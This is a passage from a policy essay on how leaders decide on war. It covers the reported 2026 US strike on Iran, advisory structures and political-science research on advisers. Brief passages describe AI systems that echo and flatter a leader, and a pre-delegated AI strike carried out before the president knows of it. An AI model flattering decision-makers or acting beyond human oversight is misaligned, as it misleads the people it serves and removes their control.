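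The administration argues that a smaller staff acts faster. White House officials complained to Axios that the council's layers of committees slowed decisions. One said that such a process might suit a president whose secretaries fought each other, but that Trump's liked one another and were there to carry out his wishes. Officials gave sanctions on Syria as an example. Trump announced that he wanted them lifted, and the secretaries then told their deputies to do it. Alexander Gray, the council's chief of staff in Trump's first term, told NOTUS that its job was to coordinate, which did not require a huge staff. One former official said the lack of bureaucracy helped Trump quickly produce a plan for ending the war in Gaza.

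Speed and secrecy helped the attackers in February 2026, because Khamenei's meeting was a brief opportunity and a leak might have kept him underground. But more than two weeks passed between Netanyahu's presentation and the attack, long enough for a few economists with security clearances to study the strait. Intelligence analysts had needed only one night to assess the Israeli plan. Secrecy also slowed some preparations. According to CNN's sources, the White House excluded military planners from the early discussions and then suddenly asked them to move forces to the Middle East.

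A small staff can still consult widely. President George H. W. Bush had about 50 people on his National Security Council staff, according to NOTUS. Before the 1991 war against Iraq, the council met repeatedly, and the Pentagon, intelligence agencies, State Department and Treasury reported on matters including sanctions and the oil market. The historian John Gans told CNN this process was the "gold standard", although Bush stopped calling formal meetings as the war went on. Bush's small staff collected the departments' views because he wanted them. In August 2026 a recently departed official told Campbell that no working-level process was feeding views up to the deputies and principals, and that four or five people advised Trump on Iran.

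Rubio's two jobs made this harder. He became acting national security adviser in May 2025 and formally took the post in September 2026 while remaining secretary of state (Curtis, 2026, *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor*). He was therefore running one of the departments whose disagreements he was supposed to report to Trump.

Nate Swanson, who advised the National Security Council on Iran in Trump's first term, told CNN that officials had then held intense, structured deliberations about Iran. In the second term, he said, the administration seemed to have abandoned the process. Trump's officials gave their reasons for cutting advisers, mainly loyalty and impatience with committees, seven months before his reported session with Grok. The smaller number of advisers in the second term, when chatbots were available, is therefore weak evidence that chatbots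 caused the cuts. Trump may also have asked an AI system about Iran without his aides knowing, but the cuts alone would have kept most of the government's Iran specialists away from the decision.

### Warnings that Trump heard

Caine's warnings show how a leader can receive information and still misjudge it. He avoided telling Trump what to do and kept asking "And then what?" According to Haberman and Swan, he might warn that one part of the operation would be difficult and then mention that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap precision-guided bombs. Caine meant these as separate points, but Trump seemed to think the second cancelled out the first. Another adviser with the same information would not have helped much unless they also corrected the misunderstanding.

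Trump had also seen earlier predictions of trouble prove wrong. Iran had responded weakly to the bombing of June 2025, and the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January had cost no American lives. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew a war with Iran would be all right, he answered, "Because it always is." Trump had grounds to discount his advisers' warnings, although Iran's rulers had much more reason to fight for survival in 2026 than in 2025.

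Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* calls what happened "permission capture", a breakdown in which good intelligence reaches a president but loses its influence because he values people who permit action over people who complicate it. The permission might come from a foreign leader, a political loyalist or an adviser who has learned that disagreement is risky. The article builds on international relations scholar Richard Betts's argument that failures often happen after the analysis, when a leader decides which warnings count.

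Permission capture overlaps with groupthink and with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Just Security argues that neither quite describes the Iran decision, because the warnings reached Trump and his advisers did not have to agree with Netanyahu. Trump needed only enough approval to treat the objections as mere caution, and caution as weakness. The last meeting fits this description well. Hegseth was the main advocate of war. Vance, Wiles and Cheung doubted the plan, but all gave Trump permission by telling him, in different words, that they would accept his decision. Two weeks into the war, Trump told Fox News Radio that his advisers spoke their minds and that their differences never amounted to much, because "I convince them all to, let's do it my way."

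Some evidence suggests that disagreement was risky. In March, officials who saw no clear strategy for ending the war were careful not to say so directly to Trump, according to a report reprinted in The Business Times. Gabbard left in May, citing her husband's health. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported that a source had told Reuters the White House forced her out amid her continuing opposition to the war. If her colleagues believed the source's account, they would have had a reason to keep quiet about later decisions.

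On a more forgiving reading, Trump faced conflicting advice and made a defensible choice. Crosscheck's *The Oval Office Warnings Before the Iran War* (2026) comes close to this view, arguing that it is misleading to say Trump "ignored" the warnings, because other senior aides and Netanyahu urged him on. Just Security rejects the idea that the advice was conflicting, because most senior officials dismissed regime change outright.

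That reply is weaker than it looks, because Trump had set regime change aside and American intelligence had told him he could achieve the two aims he kept, killing Iran's leaders and crippling its power to threaten its neighbours. The judgment about the second aim now looks too optimistic, since Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and Arab cities and closed the strait. Just Security may therefore be too generous in arguing that the warning system worked as it should. Its argument is much stronger on the strait, which Caine, Vance and Gabbard had all raised.

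Permission capture is also easier to identify after a failure. If Iran had surrendered within a week, the same meetings might have looked like a bold president overruling timid advisers. And if Trump had already made up his mind weeks earlier, the approval he received may have reassured him without affecting the decision. An AI system that echoes its user could reassure a leader in the same way, but Trump already had reassurance from Netanyahu, who brought video and the head of Mossad.

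### Where the anonymous accounts disagree

Most of this history depends on anonymous officials. Some described meetings after the war had gone badly, when they had reason to emphasise their doubts. The White House declined to comment to Haberman and Swan. A spokeswoman later told CNN it was "beyond laughable" to suggest that the relevant agencies had no part in planning the operation.

Accounts differ most about Caine. Haberman and Swan describe a worried general who laid out risks and took no position. In the Wall Street Journal's account, he and Hegseth repeatedly assured Trump that they could manage any complications. Gulf News' *Trump questions Hegseth, Caine after ‘rosy’ Iran war forecasts* relays a November report in The Atlantic that Trump was asking allies how both men, who had been among his most publicly optimistic advisers early in the war, had performed. The White House said Trump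 had full confidence in them. Caine could have warned about the risks and still promised that the forces would cope, and Trump could have remembered only the promise. But if Caine was mostly reassuring in private, fewer warnings reached Trump than Haberman and Swan's account suggests.

Sources also disagree about how many people opposed the war. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that several senior security officials advised against an attack. In Haberman and Swan's account, only Vance clearly opposed it, while Rubio preferred to keep up economic and diplomatic pressure but did not try to talk Trump out of attacking. The accounts may differ because someone recalling a meeting months later can confuse listing a war's dangers with advising against it.

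The intelligence agencies had a larger role than it first seemed. Three weeks into the war Gregory Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council under Obama, concluded in his Defense One essay that neither Gabbard nor the agencies had taken part in the decision. Later reports of the 12 February briefing and of Gabbard's visit to the Oval Office contradict him. He had based his conclusion partly on Gabbard's evasive Senate testimony and on an order that made her only an occasional member of the National Security Council. But the same order gave Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that status too, and he attended all the main meetings.

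The war paused in June under a memorandum of understanding, which soon collapsed, and fighting resumed. At the end of October Trump was considering another bombing campaign. Ynetnews' *Trump receives rare Iran strike briefing as US weighs renewed war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, briefed Trump in person alongside Hegseth, Caine and other cabinet officials. It does not name the others, so it is unclear whether Bessent and Wright attended this time.

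## Do wider circles make leaders less likely to escalate?

A wider circle does not reliably make a leader less likely to use force. Governments whose diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers can dispute one another's advice start fewer crises that end in failure. But groups show the same biases towards force as individuals, and presidents make more confrontational choices when advisers who favour force dominate the discussion. Most of this research is hard to interpret because leaders choose their own advisers, and a leader who consults few people may already have decided to fight.

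### Advice and failed crises

Tyler Jost, a political scientist at Brown University, calculates in *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) that states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they started after the Second World War. He argues that many of the leaders responsible could have known better, because officials in their own governments did. In 1999, for example, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, expected little diplomatic reaction to an incursion into Kashmir, but Pakistani diplomats knew that other countries were unlikely to put up with it.

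Jost classifies governments by how information travels between the leader and the foreign ministry, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. In an integrated system, these institutions all advise the leader and can read and dispute one another's reports. India moved towards this model after it set up a National Security Council in the late 1990s. In a siloed system, each institution reports to the leader but shares little with the others. In Pakistan in the 1990s, officials could brief the prime minister in a cabinet committee but had few ways to share information with each other beforehand. In a fragmented system, the leader keeps officials out of decisions. For much of Nikita Khrushchev's time in power, neither the Soviet foreign ministry nor the KGB had a seat on the main advisory bodies.

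Fragmentation also makes officials worse at their jobs, because those who expect the leader to ignore them have little reason to gather information. In ChinaTalk's interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost said that such officials spend their energy working out what the boss believes. They then look for information that confirms it, or write reports bland enough to keep themselves safe however things turn out. Jost doubts that many leaders allow for this by discounting good news, because people enjoy hearing that they are right.

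To test the theory, Jost recorded the institutions of 152 countries between 1946 and 2015 and compared the outcomes of the crises they started. Countries with integrated institutions were less likely than those with siloed or fragmented ones to start a crisis and then miss their main goals, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Mastro (2025) reviews the book and says its biggest statistical contribution is the finding that a country's institutions predicted its decisions in crises better than whether it was a democracy. Leaders shut officials out in some democracies and consult them in some dictatorships.

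But Jost measured how often states started crises that failed, and a state can use force often without failing. A government with better advice may drop its worst plans for war, or it may start just as many crises and choose them more carefully. As in the strike example, good advisers can talk a keen leader out of attacking or a reluctant one into it. Jost's comparison is good evidence that wide consultation prevents such failures, but weaker evidence that it prevents wars.

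Failure in a crisis is also an imperfect sign of bad judgement, because a leader can take a sensible risk and be unlucky. Jost acknowledged this to ChinaTalk, saying that someone may once win a bet with a 5% chance of success, but will eventually lose if they keep making it. He therefore looks for patterns across many crises before turning to single cases.

### Two crises under Mao

Jost's *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* examines an invasion scare in 1962, a border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969, and the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American reconnaissance aircraft in 2001. Mao Zedong was in charge during the first two, so the paper compares the same leader under different institutions.

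In the spring of 1962, Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, was preparing to invade. Mao consulted the Politburo, the army and the foreign ministry. The diplomats suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, and they checked through the Chinese and American ambassadors in Warsaw, who could talk to each other. Kennedy personally approved the reply, which reassured Beijing. Jost traced the message through American and Chinese cables and found that the Chinese cable went to all the senior members of the Politburo as well as to Mao. China mobilised its troops openly but did not attack.

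By 1969 Mao had spent years purging officials whose loyalty he doubted, and the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the foreign policy bureaucracy. He expected a Soviet attack and thought an ambush on the border would deter it. There is no sign in Soviet records that Moscow was planning an attack before the ambush in March. Afterwards the Soviet Union sent in more forces, opened another front in August and made veiled nuclear threats. Chinese diplomats had quietly doubted that the Soviet danger was as severe as Mao believed.

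The comparison is persuasive because Mao led China in both years, so his personality can't easily explain the difference. But his circumstances had changed along with his institutions. In 1962 China was recovering from a famine that his own policies had caused, which gave him reason to avoid a war whoever advised him. By 1969 the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the year before had made a Soviet attack on China look more plausible. An intact foreign ministry might have calmed Mao in 1969, but he might also have overruled it.

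Mastro raises a related doubt about all of Jost's cases. Jost looks for information that officials had and the leader lacked, but information that looks clear in hindsight was often incomplete, and officials disagreed about what it meant. Leaders can also misread good intelligence. Mastro cites research by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who found that leaders give particular weight to vivid personal impressions, such as a meeting with their opponent, while intelligence agencies concentrate on what they know how to assess, usually weapons and forces. A leader and his analysts can therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Better channels for advice do not solve this problem, as Trump's response to the warnings about the Strait of Hormuz suggests.

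American alliances also complicate the statistical result. Mastro notes that allies of the United States are more likely to have integrated institutions. They may also be more likely to get their way in a crisis because of American backing, so the estimated benefit of consultation depends on how well Jost's analysis separates the effect of institutions from the effect of that backing.

### What diplomats and defence officials know

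Some advisers are useful because of the information their departments can gather. *Informing the Leader* (Schub 2022) starts from the fact that a leader in a crisis has little time and must leave most of the fact-finding to others. Departments specialise, so some advisers mainly report on an opponent's politics, such as whether its government is united or willing to give in, while others report on its military strength. Because political attributes are harder to assess, advisers who deal with them tend to express more uncertainty.

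Robert Schub tested this by coding more than 5,000 documents from American crises during the Cold War, partly by computer and partly by hand. He found that an adviser's office affected the kind of information she gave and how sure she sounded about it. This differs from an older theory that officials recommend whatever suits their department, so that a general asks for bombing and a diplomat for talks.

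If he is right, a leader who leaves out the foreign ministry may get advice that is overconfident as well as incomplete. In February 2026, analysts could estimate within a range how many missiles Iran had, but it was much harder to judge the political question of whether its rulers would surrender before they closed the strait. A group that discusses mostly military questions can easily forget how little it knows about political ones.

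More uncertainty does not always make leaders more restrained, however. A leader who is unsure what an enemy intends may wait, or he may strike early in case the worst is true. Schub's documents are also all American. Because they record what officials told their superiors, they are better evidence about the advice than about its effect on a president's decision.

### Insiders who can remove a leader

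Some autocrats have advisers who can remove them from power. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks asked which dictatorships start military conflicts. She classified them by whether powerful insiders could hold the leader to account, and whether those insiders were civilians or soldiers. In a personalist regime, one man controls the army, the party and appointments, and nobody can easily punish him for a disastrous war. A UW–Madison profile of Weeks gives Saddam Hussein and Mao as examples. In a junta, military officers have influence over the leader, and in what Weeks calls a machine, a civilian party elite does.

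Weeks then compared how often each kind of government started conflicts. Civilian regimes with powerful insiders were no more belligerent overall than democracies, while personalist regimes and juntas were more belligerent. Juntas also have powerful insiders, but Weeks argues that army officers are more likely than party officials to see force as useful. Officers who can overthrow a leader may do so because they think he has been too timid.

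Weeks supports the idea that accountability restrains leaders, but she also argues that personalist regimes tend to bring to power men who are unusually willing to use force. Part of these regimes' aggression may therefore come from the leader himself, and adding a committee around him would not remove it. Juntas may also be common in countries with hostile neighbours, which would make them fight more often whatever their officers believed. A powerful civilian elite does not guarantee peace, since the Soviet Politburo sent troops to Afghanistan in 1979.

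### Biases in groups

Laboratory-style experiments can separate the effect of a group from the effect of the person who chose it, because the researchers assign people to groups. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, ran three large experiments on biases that can push people towards conflict. One is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. Another is the intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that an opponent did something on purpose. They also tested whether people take greater risks when they face a loss. A commander with this bias would choose a coin toss between losing no soldiers and losing 110 over losing 50 for certain, even though the coin toss loses 55 on average.

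Groups were as biased as individuals, and it made no significant difference whether one member had the final say or everyone decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that the work challenges the idea that groups correct bad decisions. Joshua Kertzer said that if setbacks in Ukraine made Vladimir Putin keener to take risks, discussing the war with a group would probably not have made him more careful.

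These experiments are the clearest evidence against the idea that more people means more caution, and random assignment makes them easier to interpret than the historical data. But they test whether discussion makes people less biased, and leave out most of the other things advisers supply. The participants had only a scenario to discuss. None had served in the opponent's capital or read a secret report the others had not seen, and none could resign or refuse to carry out the decision. A cabinet could share all three biases and still stop a war because the defence minister knew the army had run out of shells.

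### Hawks in the room

The best evidence on what advisers want comes from *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024), which draws on archival records of 2,685 discussions between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The study uses machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 decision makers was, then compares those estimates with the advice given in each discussion and the policy that followed.

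Hawkish advisers gave more hawkish advice. Presidents were also more likely to choose confrontation as hawks came to dominate the debate, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own disposition. MIT SSP's *Advisers in Foreign Policy* (2026), a seminar announcement, describes later and larger work by Kertzer that uses nearly 700,000 pages of minutes, transcripts and briefing papers from the National Security Council's first four decades. It again finds that hawks and doves gave systematically different advice.

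On this evidence, adding hawks to a president's circle of advisers makes war more likely, and adding doves makes it less likely. An AI system that displaced hawks could therefore make war less likely, while a president who used one to get around a dovish secretary of state would be more likely to go to war.

The method relies on machine-learning estimates of people's hawkishness, and some of these will be wrong. A president's general disposition is also different from his intentions in a particular week. If he invites the hawks to a meeting because he is already leaning towards force, the records will show hawks in the room before a confrontational decision that he would have made anyway.

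Advisers can influence a leader without persuading him, by controlling the agenda or applying political pressure, as Jost, Kertzer and colleagues describe in *The Role of Advisors*. The political scientist Elizabeth Saunders examines this pressure in *The Insiders' Game* (2024). Generals, legislators and cabinet members can damage a leader by criticising his policy in public, so he makes concessions on appointments, strategy or the use of force to win their support. Saunders argues that this bargaining tends to favour hawks, partly because leaders with a reputation as doves feel a greater need to prove themselves. In 2009 Barack Obama, who had doubts about a larger war in Afghanistan, sent 30,000 more troops after his commander's bleak assessment leaked to the press. A leader who bypasses powerful hawks can avoid making concessions for a while, but the hawks may demand larger ones once they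 find out.

The leader's own experience affects what he gets from advisers. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, treats the leader as someone who delegates work to advisers and has to check it. She compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Paul Wolfowitz held senior posts in the run-up to both wars. George H. W. Bush had run the CIA and served eight years as vice-president, while George W. Bush had been governor of Texas. Saunders argues that an inexperienced leader is worse at monitoring his advisers, and that an experienced team cannot make up for this.

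The September 2001 attacks also came between the two wars, so the comparison can't show that experience made the difference. But if Saunders is right, a novice leader benefits less than a veteran from a wide circle of advisers. A novice would probably also struggle to judge an AI system's answers. He could use the system to prepare sharper questions for his advisers, a kind of checking Saunders thinks novices do badly, but he would still have to recognise a poor reply.

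### Consensus and unusual options

People who have worked in government often complain that consultation removes the most interesting ideas. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that a large bureaucracy "confuses wise policy with smooth administration", a line Jost quotes. Kissinger also joked about officials who offer a president nuclear war, surrender and the present policy, so that only the last looks possible.

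The complaint makes sense given how committees work. Each department can object to a plan that threatens its budget, allies or standing, and departments trade favours to protect what they care about most. After several rounds, the surviving option is one that every department can tolerate. A strange idea usually has no department to defend it, and junior officials may drop it before the leader hears of it.

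Some of those strange ideas are peaceful. Nixon and Kissinger kept their 1971 approach to China secret from most of the State Department, whose officials might have leaked it or attached conditions to it. In November 1977, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he was willing to go to Jerusalem to address the Israeli parliament. His foreign minister, Ismail Fahmy, resigned in protest. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty 16 months later. Kennedy's secret promise about the missiles in Turkey also helped keep the peace.

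These cases show that bypassing advisers can serve peace, but not how often it does. Kissinger was defending his own way of working, and people celebrate secret diplomacy when it succeeds. Eden used the same kind of secrecy to plan the invasion of Egypt. If consensus removes unusual options of every kind, it prevents some surprising peace offers as well as some surprising wars. Nobody has counted which is more common, and the answer probably depends on how good the leader's private ideas are.

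Defenders of the interagency process accept that it is slow. The American Interest's *Don't Retire the National Security Act* (2017) attributes the delay to competing interests and the checks and balances that protect them, which it describes as a drawback of democratic government. The essay adds that results depend on the wisdom of the people in office, which no committee structure can supply. This is a better defense against the complaint about speed than against the complaint that unusual options don't reach the leader, since a process can take months and still not produce a peace plan for the leader to consider.

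Too many views can also leave a group unable to decide. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, contrast groupthink with polythink, in which advisers' views differ so much that the group splits and may appear unable to act. Inaction is often safe before a war, but once one has begun, a divided government may be unable to agree on terms for ending it.

Wider participation can also confuse the opponent. *Lost in Transmission* (Jost 2025) argues that when several departments communicate with a foreign government, the message it receives can differ from what the leader meant. A leader might intend a limited warning while the defence ministry moves enough ships to suggest an invasion. How serious this is depends on how the departments work together, so a leader could reduce the problem without excluding them, for example by letting diplomats and officers see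 each other's messages before they go out.

### Leaders choose their advisers

Except in the experiments, the leaders in these studies helped choose their advisers. This makes it hard to tell whether a narrow circle leads to war or leaders who want war narrow their circles.

Suppose 100 leaders each face a crisis. Half want war from the start, and half are undecided. Of the 50 who want war, 40 keep their circle small and 10 consult widely. Of the 50 undecided, 10 keep it small and 40 consult widely. Advice doesn't change anyone's decision. Six in ten of those who want war end up fighting, and so does one in ten of the undecided.

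| Circle | Leaders who want war | Undecided leaders | Wars | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 10 | 25 | 50% |
| Wide | 10 | 40 | 10 | 20% |

A researcher who knew only the size of each leader's circle and the outcome would find that leaders with small circles went to war two and a half times as often as those with wide ones. She might recommend wider consultation, but it would not prevent any of the wars.

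A leader who has already decided to fight may consult widely so that others share the blame, as Lyndon Johnson may have done over Vietnam in July 1965. If many leaders do this, wide circles will look more dangerous than they are, and statistical comparisons could miss a real restraining effect.

Choosing top foreign policy advisers is one of a new leader's first tasks (Malis 2023), so much of the selection takes place before any crisis. *Foreign Policy Appointments*, a version of the same research, asks why a leader would not always make the appointment that strengthens his position abroad or his standing at home. Such appointments must have some drawback, which leaders in different situations will weigh differently. *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* (Jost 2025) attributes the way officials exert influence to two things, the criteria leaders use to select them and how centralised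 decisions are. If a president selects advisers who agree with him, their views will closely match his decisions even if he never listens to them.

Jost partly answers this problem by arguing that leaders shut officials out because they fear them politically, especially when their own survival depends on domestic affairs. Mao doubted his officials' revolutionary zeal, and Johnson worried that a public fight over Vietnam would endanger his social programmes. If that is the usual motive, leaders narrow their circles for reasons that have little to do with wanting war. Nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one of Jost's types to another, most of them years into their time in office, which a fixed personality can't explain.

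But a leader who fears a coup by his own officials might want a foreign victory to strengthen his position. He would then have both a narrow circle and a separate reason to fight. Jost's statistical comparisons of leaders in similar situations can reduce this problem, but only to the extent that researchers can measure how threatened a leader feels.

Accidental absences allow a cleaner test. Vance's trip abroad in February 2026 and Kosygin's reported illness in December 1979 each kept a sceptic out of an important meeting for reasons unrelated to how much the leader wanted war. A researcher who collected several hundred such absences could compare what leaders decided with and without their most cautious minister in the room. The comparison would probably understate the effect of permanent exclusion, because a minister who misses one meeting can object the next day, as Vance did.

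### Numbers, information or the freedom to object?

Consulting more people is the least supported way to restrain leaders. Kertzer and colleagues found no benefit from having more people consider the same problem, and Jost argues that extra participants help only if they bring expertise and see the world differently.

There is better evidence for the value of varied information, at least as a protection against wars that fail. Jost's comparison of countries supports it, and Schub's documents suggest that it helps because diplomats and defence officials know different things with different degrees of certainty. The diverse groups in the experiments did no better than the others, but their members differed as people and had no separate sources of information. Advisers who differ in age, party and temperament may likewise all have read the same briefing.

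Variety is not enough if nobody checks the information. The leader of a siloed government hears from every department, but Jost finds that such governments start more failed crises than integrated ones, because no official can correct another's report. A leader who privately questions an AI system with access to every department's papers would be in a similar position. The system might point out where two reports conflict, but the officials who wrote them would not see its answer and could not tell the leader if it had misunderstood.

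The effect of being free to object is harder to assess because nobody has isolated it. Integrated institutions give officials both access to information and a chance to dispute it, so Jost's data can't show how much each contributes. The insiders in Weeks's research can remove the leader, which is a stronger power than objecting. Most ministers in a democracy can only resign, complain or leak. An experiment could separate the two effects, at least on a small scale, by giving each member of a group a different piece of information and varying whether they may contradict the person in charge.

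Whether advisers' freedom to object makes escalation more or less likely also depends on what they want. Officers in a junta are free to object to peace, as Kennedy's generals were during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

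## Which delays would consulting an AI system remove?

Asking an AI system can save much of the time that officials spend writing papers and answering a leader's questions before a decision about war. It would do little to shorten the time that ships, aircrews and allied governments need before a strike, but the leader could decide earlier, while fewer people knew he was considering one.

### From idea to strike

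A decision to attack another country usually passes through the steps below, though leaders skip some and take others out of order. The table shows roughly how long each has taken.

| Step | How long it has taken | What an AI system could do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a view | Hours or days of asking around | Explain the country and its likely reactions in minutes | Things said recently in private |
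| Intelligence assessment | One night for the Israeli plan in February 2026 | Summarise and compare reports | Collecting secrets and judging the sources |
| Military options | A day for a first rough target list against North Korea in 1969 | Draft options and look for gaps | Current facts about crews, weapons and bases |
| Legal opinion | About three months in Britain before the Iraq war | Draft an opinion in minutes | An official who answers for it |
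| Cabinet | 48 hours' notice of papers for a British committee | Write the papers | Ministers' agreement |
| Legislature | Four days in the US Congress in 1991, three weeks in 2002 | Draft a resolution and speeches | Votes |
| Allies | Months of talks with Turkey before the Iraq war | Draft and translate requests | Permission to use bases and airspace |
| Order and execution | 48 to 72 hours for aircraft carriers to be ready to strike North Korea in 1969 | Help with schedules and targets | Commanders and crews |

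Officials spend much of this time waiting, and AI does not shorten the wait. Lord Goldsmith's opinion on Iraq took three months partly because Blair's aides did not want it yet, so a system that drafts opinions in a minute would have saved very little time.

The time saved is also a poor measure of the scrutiny lost. No rule tells a leader whom to consult while he is still forming a view. A leader who wondered on a Sunday evening how Iran would react to an attack might once have telephoned an adviser, who would have answered and then asked why he wanted to know. Asking an AI system saves him perhaps half an hour, but he also avoids that question. An adviser could still change his mind fairly easily at this stage because he has made no commitments.

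Intelligence assessment can already be quick. Getting a summary in ten minutes instead of overnight would have made little difference to the Iran decision, which took more than two weeks. The risk is that a leader who can consult the underlying reports stops asking analysts for their judgement. The leader would then have the reports but nobody's opinion on which sources tend to exaggerate.

Military planning takes longer because a usable plan depends on facts that change daily. In April 1969 North Korea shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. Wampler (2010) reports in *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?*, a collection of declassified documents, that the United States had no full retaliation plans setting out the forces needed, the timing and the likely effects. The day after the attack, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird sent the White House a rough list of possible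 air strikes. By the summer the Pentagon had nearly 25 options, including limited nuclear attacks. An AI system could have expanded the first list within an hour, but planners would still have had to find out which aircraft could fly.

American presidents can get legal advice quickly, and their lawyers have reasons to be accommodating. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel both advises the president and settles legal disputes between departments. Neal Katyal argues in *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006) that this dual role leaves the office "too tempted to tell the President what he wants to hear". Katyal had just won a Supreme Court case against George W. Bush's administration, so he was not a neutral observer. But if he is right, a president gains little by replacing a compliant lawyer with a compliant AI system. The system would matter earlier, because the president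 could learn the strongest arguments for a strike before any lawyer knew he was considering one, and then ask his lawyers to find fault with those arguments.

A leader who consults a cabinet, a legislature or an ally usually wants agreement as well as advice. A president can also bypass Congress without help from AI, as Trump did over Venezuela.

### Controlling three million employees

Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that his successor, General Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, says he thinks AI could get such orders carried out. He starts from the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. Courts have argued about this for two centuries,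 mostly over whom the president may fire, but Rozenshtein says the bigger limit on presidential control has always been practical. One person can't supervise nearly three million employees, who may delay an order, misread it or never learn what the president wants.

AI would loosen that limit in two ways. A president could have software read officials' emails and memos for signs of disagreement. Rozenshtein cites an early attempt by the Department of Government Efficiency, which used a Meta model to review employees' accounts of their work, though he doesn't know how far it got. The president could also have a model trained on his speeches, orders and social media posts, and correct it from time to time by reviewing a sample of its answers. Officials would then have to clear their decisions with the model, which would in effect apply the president's views to every wetlands permit, including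 those he had never heard of.

Most of this argument does not carry over to the decision to start a war. In their conversation *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, and Rozenshtein discuss an attack on 2 September 2025, when American forces struck a boat near Venezuela twice. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith doubted that a model of Trump's preferences could have given the commander a better answer. Rozenshtein replied that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would matter least in prominent cases like this one, where the people around the president already have a fair idea of what he wants. He also thought such a model would be least useful inside the White House, which handles relatively few decisions. Going to war is about as prominent as a decision can be, and a president who wants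 a war can tell the defence secretary directly.

Goldsmith also noted that when departments argue, they bring up facts the president did not know. Losing those facts would be more serious in a decision about war than in one about wetlands. Rozenshtein answered that nobody yet knows whether AI could supply them. A model trained only on Trump's preferences in February 2026 would probably have predicted that he would like Netanyahu's plan, but it would have had no reason to mention, as American analysts did, that the promised uprising was unlikely.

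The argument applies better before and after the decision, when thousands of people have to write plans, move munitions and book ports. A president could use a system that read their messages to learn that the Pentagon had not started the plan he had asked for, and perhaps which colonel had called it foolish. If officers knew this, some would stop putting their doubts in writing, which would make those doubts harder for anyone to find, including the president.

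Rozenshtein also describes an attack that happens too fast for anyone to object. At 3.47 a.m. a foreign AI system probes the American electricity grid, and within three minutes an American system, using authority delegated in advance, disables the attacker's air defences. The president learns of it only at breakfast. Rozenshtein uses the example to argue that Congress and the courts could not oversee such operations. But the president has lost control too, which fits poorly with an argument about presidential power. In this kind of attack AI removes even the final delay, because no crew has to fly to a target.

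Rozenshtein claims, more modestly, that AI continues a long trend in which better communications gave presidents more power. He notes that Abraham Lincoln could telegraph orders straight to General George McClellan during the Civil War, but that McClellan could ignore them.

### Subordinates who slow an order

According to Bob Woodward's book *Fear*, Trump telephoned his defence secretary, James Mattis, in April 2017, after a chemical attack killed Syrian civilians, and said he wanted President Bashar al-Assad killed. Mattis said he would follow the order, but then told aides, "We're not going to do any of that," as Fortune (2018) reported from the book. The Pentagon instead planned a conventional air strike on Syrian military sites, according to The Hill's *Trump wanted to assassinate Assad after chemical attack*. American missiles hit a Syrian air base three days after the chemical attack.

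Trump said in 2018 that killing Assad "was never even contemplated", according to The Washington Times (2020). But in 2020 he told Fox News, "I had him all set," and "Mattis didn't want to do it," according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says He Wanted to Kill Assad After Earlier Denying It* (2020). A Pentagon spokesman told reporters that Woodward had never interviewed Mattis or checked the quotations with him. Mattis denied using contemptuous words about Trump, as Israel Hayom (2018) reported, but his statement did not address the request about Assad.

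Trump's later remark makes it fairly likely that he raised the idea and Mattis opposed it, but it doesn't show whether Mattis told him so at the time. If Mattis objected openly, Trump accepted his advice, and AI would weaken that check only if it led Trump to stop asking him. If Mattis pretended to obey, the idea went no further because Trump did not follow up. An AI system could have suggested the obvious follow-up questions, such as who was writing the plan and when it would be ready. Trump also said he "could have lived either way", so a president who cared more might have asked them without help.

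Delay also affected Richard Nixon's response to the loss of the EC-121, though with less deliberate resistance. Morton Halperin, who worked on the National Security Council staff, told NPR that Nixon had decided to bomb the North Korean air base from which the attackers had apparently flown, and had ordered an aircraft carrier to move within range. Halperin said Nixon then held a press conference that many in Congress took to mean he would not retaliate. They praised his restraint, and he dropped the plan (KPBS, 2010).

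The carriers needed two to three days to get ready, long enough for the praise to arrive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon warned, reasonably, that limited strikes might start a wider war. According to the CIA, a North Korean minister told the Soviet ambassador on 16 April that North Korea was ready to meet "total war with total war", though he may have been bluffing.

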